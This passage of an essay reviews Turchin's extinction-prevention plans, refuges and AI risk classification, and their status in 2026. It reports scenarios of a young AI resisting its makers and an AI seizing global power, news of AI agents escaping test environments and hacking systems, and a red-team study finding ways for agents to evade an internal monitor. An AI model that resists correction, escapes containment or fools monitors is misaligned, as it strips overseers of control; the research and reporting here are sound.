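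This is candid, but it means the total came first and the individual risks had to fit it, so they cannot count as evidence for the total. The two authorities also disagree, because 30 percent in 200 years is only about 16 percent per century, and Rees's figure was for civilization rather than the species.

The reply concerned risks, but Turchin's estimates for the plans are no better founded. If they too show only relative stakes, the ranking may still hold, but the calculation of the plans' combined effect does not, because it depends on the absolute values, which are arbitrary. Multiplying every chance by five would preserve the ratios, but the plans together would then succeed about 89 percent of the time and reduce the risk about tenfold, from 50 percent to about 5.

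Turchin and Denkenberger later set out the difficulties more fully. An event that can happen only once has no frequency to measure, hard data are scarce for nearly all technological risks, and the chance of one disaster depends on whether others come first. They recommended stating only the order of magnitude of a probability, or even a range covering two orders. They argued that the exact value rarely affects what people should do, since an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25 percent chance. Such estimates can help someone decide whether to act but not which plan to choose, because Turchin's 10 percent for Plan A and 1 percent for Plan B are only one order of magnitude apart and could fall within the same range.

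How a question is asked may affect even the order of magnitude of the estimate. In a survey cited by titotal, college graduates gave a median chance of 5 percent that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to state the chance as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Turchin states all his estimates as percentages, and he gives three very different plans the same 10 percent, which looks like a way of saying that each is unlikely to work but worth trying.

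Researchers now treat such figures with similar caution. In his 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge cites the long survival of humans and their close relatives, which suggests that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any year. Estimates for human-made dangers, by contrast, he finds to be based largely on expert judgement. In the best-known estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI. Ord claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to assume some guesswork. If one in six is right, Turchin's starting figure was three times too high, and his plans, if independent, would leave a risk of about 12 percent.

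*Extinction of the human species* also questions whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh still considers them well worth preventing, and argues that a civilization that deals with them will be better able to handle a threat that could cause extinction. This argument favours resilience, to which Turchin gave a 1 percent chance.

Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are correct. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models a question from a large survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, while nearly all the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10 percent. These models learn from human writing, so they may be repeating the figures that appear most often in it.

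Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but forecasters can be tested on nearer events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The experts' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either figure. However, both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They also gave AI a lower chance of causing extinction, 0.38 percent compared with the experts' 3 percent.

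## The revised plan of 2018 and how it stands in 2026

The 2018 article in which Turchin gave his shorter set of percentages also rearranged the plans. It moved resilience and space colonization from Plan A to Plan B, and grouped friendly AI, previously a separate branch, with world government under the heading "world takeover". The chart he had been revising up to 2017 already showed most of these changes, but the article gave the reasons for them.

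The first move follows from Turchin's rule that Plan A should act on causes. Food stores and Mars colonies help people survive a war or an engineered virus but do not make either less likely, so he grouped them with refuges as ways to withstand, escape or hide from a catastrophe.

The second move reflects a bigger change in his thinking. In 2015 friendly AI looked like a research program whose last step was unusually ambitious. By 2018 Turchin was dividing methods of global control into peaceful and revolutionary ones. An AI that stops every dangerous project on Earth is a revolutionary method because it has to take power from whoever holds it. He thought such an AI would need to be a military system at some stage. It would also have to work on the first attempt, which he considered very unlikely, and a failure would leave behind a hostile AI that prevented anyone from building a better one.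 His other revolutionary method is a totalitarian world government, which might emerge from a world war or seize power with a superweapon.

Yet he also wrote that a control system run by a superintelligence would be the most stable solution in the long run. The two views are compatible, because one concerns how to get such a system and the other how stable it would be once in place. But the peaceful plans also end in worldwide surveillance run with AI, so they differ from a takeover mainly in how people get there and who ends up in charge.

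The new arrangement is closer to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of prevention, containment and recovery. Plan A now roughly matches prevention and Plan B roughly matches recovery, but containment has no plan of its own. Turchin mentioned slowing or limiting a catastrophe as an intermediate step, and put quarantine in a minor branch of Plan A. This is a weakness for pandemics, where much of the useful work happens between the first cases and worldwide spread. Plan C has no counterpart in the three layers because it starts after all of them have failed.

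### The combination Turchin preferred

Turchin's own choice avoids both kinds of takeover. It begins with decentralized monitoring and with raising awareness of global risks, in the hope that governments will then cooperate. A "super UN" founded on world democracy might follow, with a mandate to deal with global problems, and it would later acquire a narrow AI Nanny. He chose nuclear submarines, remote islands and bunkers for Plan B, and engraved metal disks and frozen DNA buried near the Moon's poles for Plan C.

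He compared this with the projects of Elon Musk, which he regarded as the only comprehensive plan that anyone was publicly pursuing. Musk had backed OpenAI for safe AI, Neuralink for brain implants, and electric cars and solar power against global warming. He also planned a Mars colony of a million people as a backup, and the first Falcon Heavy rocket carried a disk of data. Turchin liked the way these projects could share money and technology, but he doubted that Musk had chosen the right ones. He thought a Mars colony would be expensive and fragile and would protect against few risks, and that the disk would be safer on the Moon.

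Musk was the agent of his own plan, whereas Turchin admitted that his "suggested plan has no agent." It describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not united, so individuals and states have to find their own place in it.

The gap affects even the first step, because someone has to become worried enough to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization over AI. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and misjudge exponential growth. They become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this concern will create demand for structural measures that also reduce the larger risks. It might, but the public could also be satisfied with laws that address only jobs.

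### Submarines, islands and the Moon

Turchin did his most detailed work on Plans B and C. With Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University he costed the conversion of nuclear submarines into refuges, using published figures on existing vessels. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), set out eight stages:

| Stage | Time independent of the surface | Price in dollars | Earliest date |
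|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | 3–4 months | 0 | Now |
| The same, with survival as an extra mission | 4 months | 1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine rebuilt | 6 months | About 1 billion | 2025 |
| One new, specially designed submarine | 2 years or more | 2 billion | 2030 |
| A very large "ark" | 10–100 years | 20 billion | 2040 |
| A fleet of about ten | 2 years or more | 100 billion | 2040 |
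| The fleet, with a port island for each vessel | 50 years | 200 billion | 2040–2050 |
| Future high-technology submarines | Hundreds of years | No estimate | After 2050 |

(The range in Turchin's 2018 summary, 1 million to 100 billion dollars with 5 to 30 years of preparation, leaves out the dearest stage.)

Turchin and Green use the American Ohio-class submarine as their example. It has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. If the same weight of supplies replaced the missiles, and each person used 5 kilograms a day, the supplies would last five years. Turchin and Green think a submarine could go about that long without an overhaul in port, though the longest submergence on record is about three months.

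Turchin and Green considered the cheap second stage the best value. Navies would recruit more women and load seeds, textbooks and survival equipment, which could turn the submarines already at sea into 20 to 60 refuges. One crew might be enough to repopulate the Earth, since genetic evidence suggests that groups of around 70 people settled Polynesia and the New World. But they gave a submarine refuge only a 1 to 10 percent chance of securing human survival, depending on the event, and expected it to be no help against a hostile superintelligence.

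The philosopher Nick Beckstead had been more doubtful about refuges in general. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he found the expected cost per life saved unimpressive, though the cost per future generation allowed to exist might look much better. He thought refuges would matter mainly in a pandemic or after the use of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed for lasting contamination, and he found neither scenario very plausible. Turchin and Green replied that new technology was making both more likely. But they conceded that submarine refuges suit a world of slow technological change. The technological change that supports their reply to Beckstead therefore also brings dangers that no submarine can survive.

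Island refuges need less engineering. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Turchin and Green, is a preliminary scan that applies criteria from earlier work on refuges to geographic data. A good island is remote and fertile, has high ground against tsunamis, and supports perhaps 100 to 1,000 people. Turchin and Green compared 15 of about a million islands and favored Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 kilometers from Réunion. It has no airport, about 45 residents at a scientific station, and 3,000 sheep. It also has no large trees for building ships, so survivors could be stuck there permanently.

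The basic idea has a precedent in New Caledonia and American Samoa, which kept out the 1918 influenza by quarantine and recorded no deaths from it. Turchin and Green concluded that islands are best for long but weak catastrophes, and submarines and bunkers for short, violent ones. A submarine with a bunker and a harbor on a remote island would suit both.

The Moon archive is meant for use if all of this fails. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) reviewed storage materials, lunar temperatures and impact rates to see what could last 100 million years, their rough guess at how long another intelligent species might take to evolve. They describe the archive as a bargain between parties who can never negotiate. The finders would learn how humanity died and perhaps avoid the same end, and in return they would recreate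 humans from the DNA. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that nothing would stop the finders from taking the information without doing so.

Data could survive a few meters below the surface almost anywhere on the Moon, but biological samples need a constant temperature below 77 kelvin. Shackleton, the south polar crater that Turchin and Denkenberger recommend, is slightly too warm for them at 88 to 90 kelvin, while Hermite in the north is 26 kelvin. The finders would also need a marker to lead them to the site. To be visible from Earth through an early telescope, a pattern of craters would need craters about 500 meters across, each made by a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tons. A cheaper pattern would probably go unnoticed until the finders had spaceflight, by which time they might already have the technologies the message warns about.

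Sending a disk on someone else's lander would cost about 20,000 dollars, compared with a billion for a dedicated mission. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the first disks to arrive in the early 2020s. The Odysseus lander carried a data storage unit to the Moon in February 2024, according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth*, but it landed on its side. According to the 2018 paper, small meteorites destroy anything on the lunar surface within roughly 10 million years, a tenth of the time required.

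*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a record for human survivors, who might take existential risk more seriously if they had a chronology of the disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger had seen less need for such a record, because they thought survivors could probably reconstruct most of civilization anyway.

### AI by level of power

None of these refuges helps much against AI, which Turchin considered the biggest risk. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) collects scenarios from earlier literature and adds new ones. It sorts them by how powerful the AI is and by who is responsible, whether a careless programmer, a malicious group, a company that puts profit before safety, or the AI itself.

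Narrow AI is good at particular tasks and depends on people, so the main dangers are accidents and misuse. Young AI is slightly more capable than humans and has begun to improve itself, but its makers could still stop it, which gives it a reason to resist them. Mature AI has already taken over, and the danger is that its goals are wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger counted several dozen scenarios and expected the risk to peak after the first AI starts improving itself and before one or more AIs hold global power. They inferred that no single safety method is enough, because a technique for controlling a superintelligence would probably be useless against people misusing a narrow system.

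That conclusion is a problem for the AI Nanny. Keeping it narrow avoids the later dangers but not the early ones, and because it would be connected to cameras all over the world, a fault in it would affect every country.

Turchin and Denkenberger drafted the colour scale in 2017, with six levels from white to purple. The lower levels are defined by the probability of extinction within a century: green is 0.00001 to 0.001 percent, yellow 0.001 to 0.1, orange 0.1 to 10, and red 10 to 100. They rate AI red, although a second table in the same paper gives unaligned AI a probability of 1 to 10 percent, which is orange. The red rating fits that probability only because they let severity raise a colour, and they thought such an AI could destroy all life on Earth.

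The colours also correspond to levels of action. Red calls for measures such as rationing and strict regulation, and purple for an economy on a war footing. In 2017 they knew of no purple risk, but said AI would become one if people could be sure that strong AI would arrive within the century and probably turn out badly. They also suggested moving a risk up one colour when prevention must happen within about five years.

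### The objection to surveillance

If every version of Plan A ends in worldwide surveillance, a good argument against such surveillance counts against all of them. Cremer and Kemp (2024) offer one in *Democratising Risk*. They mainly criticize Bostrom, who had suggested that some technologies might be so dangerous that everyone would have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Turchin is less specific about his preferred end state, but he too writes as a transhumanist and reaches a similar conclusion.

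Cremer and Kemp argue that fear helps governments claim emergency powers, and that no fear is greater than the fear of extinction. Governments tend to keep those powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions are still the basis for much of the country's surveillance. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that this surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks. The organizations most likely to create a catastrophic technology, such as armed forces, huge technology firms and powerful states, are often the ones that would operate the surveillance cameras.

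Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and votes to decide which risks are worth taking, because everyone bears the risk and so should have a say. They also expect this to produce better decisions, citing research in which diverse groups outperformed groups of individually better problem-solvers. They think voters would block any policy that sacrificed large numbers of living people. They argue that a society could ban or delay a dangerous technology instead of watching everybody. Their example is the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on weather modification.

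Turchin shares some of this worry. He lists a totalitarian world government only as an undesirable possibility and stresses that he is not advocating it. He warns that such a government could not correct itself, would be open to unlimited corruption and catastrophic mistakes, and would probably use AI for constant video surveillance and even thought control. He notes that many people regard permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk in its own right. His "super UN" is supposed to be democratic, but he does not explain how voters would restrain a system that has to watch every country equally. A country that voted to leave would become the kind of haven for dangerous work that he wants to eliminate.

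Cremer and Kemp's proposal has the opposite weakness, because someone has to find out who is breaking a ban. Weather modification was an easy case, since it takes aircraft and a state to fly them. Their argument works best when a few large organizations create the danger, and worst when a small group could do it with a virus. A few large companies currently build the most advanced AI, so inspectors can watch them without watching the whole population.

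### The plan in 2026

In 2015 Turchin assumed that strong AI would arrive around 2050, so his chart places superintelligence and other advanced defences after that date. The AI classification relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061.

Progress has been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. These are largely software tasks, so the result does not show that AI can do everything people can, but it does make 2050 look like a very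 late date to plan around.

AI may also be entering the stage that Turchin and Denkenberger called "young", which begins when a system improves itself with human help. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

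This upsets the order of Turchin's preferred plan, in which cooperation and a "super UN" come before powerful AI. In 2018 he wrote that international control suits short time horizons or a stagnating technology, and that AI is better for controlling an "exponentially exploding future". That reasoning now supports the takeover branch, which he thought least likely to work at the first attempt. The companies' behavior most resembles an option on his chart called "create AI soon", which he had marked "bad plan?".

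Plan A1.1, international control, was supposed to lead to a world authority. So far, the United States has only a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, 2026 (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Turchin and Denkenberger's rule about urgent risks would probably now move AI from red to purple, and voluntary audits fall far short of a war footing.

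Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing, in which case the EU could inspect models on sale but not the experiments in which they escape.

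Decentralized monitoring has also made some progress, though with the companies' permission. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. This is close to what Turchin wanted when he proposed that professionals check one another's work. In 2018 he cited OpenAI itself as an example of openness, but *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now have internal models far more powerful than any they have made public.

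All these arrangements are regional or voluntary, and the six companies in the American accord are all American. In a newsletter on Russia, Turchin (2019) had already observed that most work on preventing global catastrophes happens in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden. He warned that even the best policies there may not help if the catastrophe begins in another country. He was thinking of Russia, with its advanced technology, poor management and high tolerance of risk.
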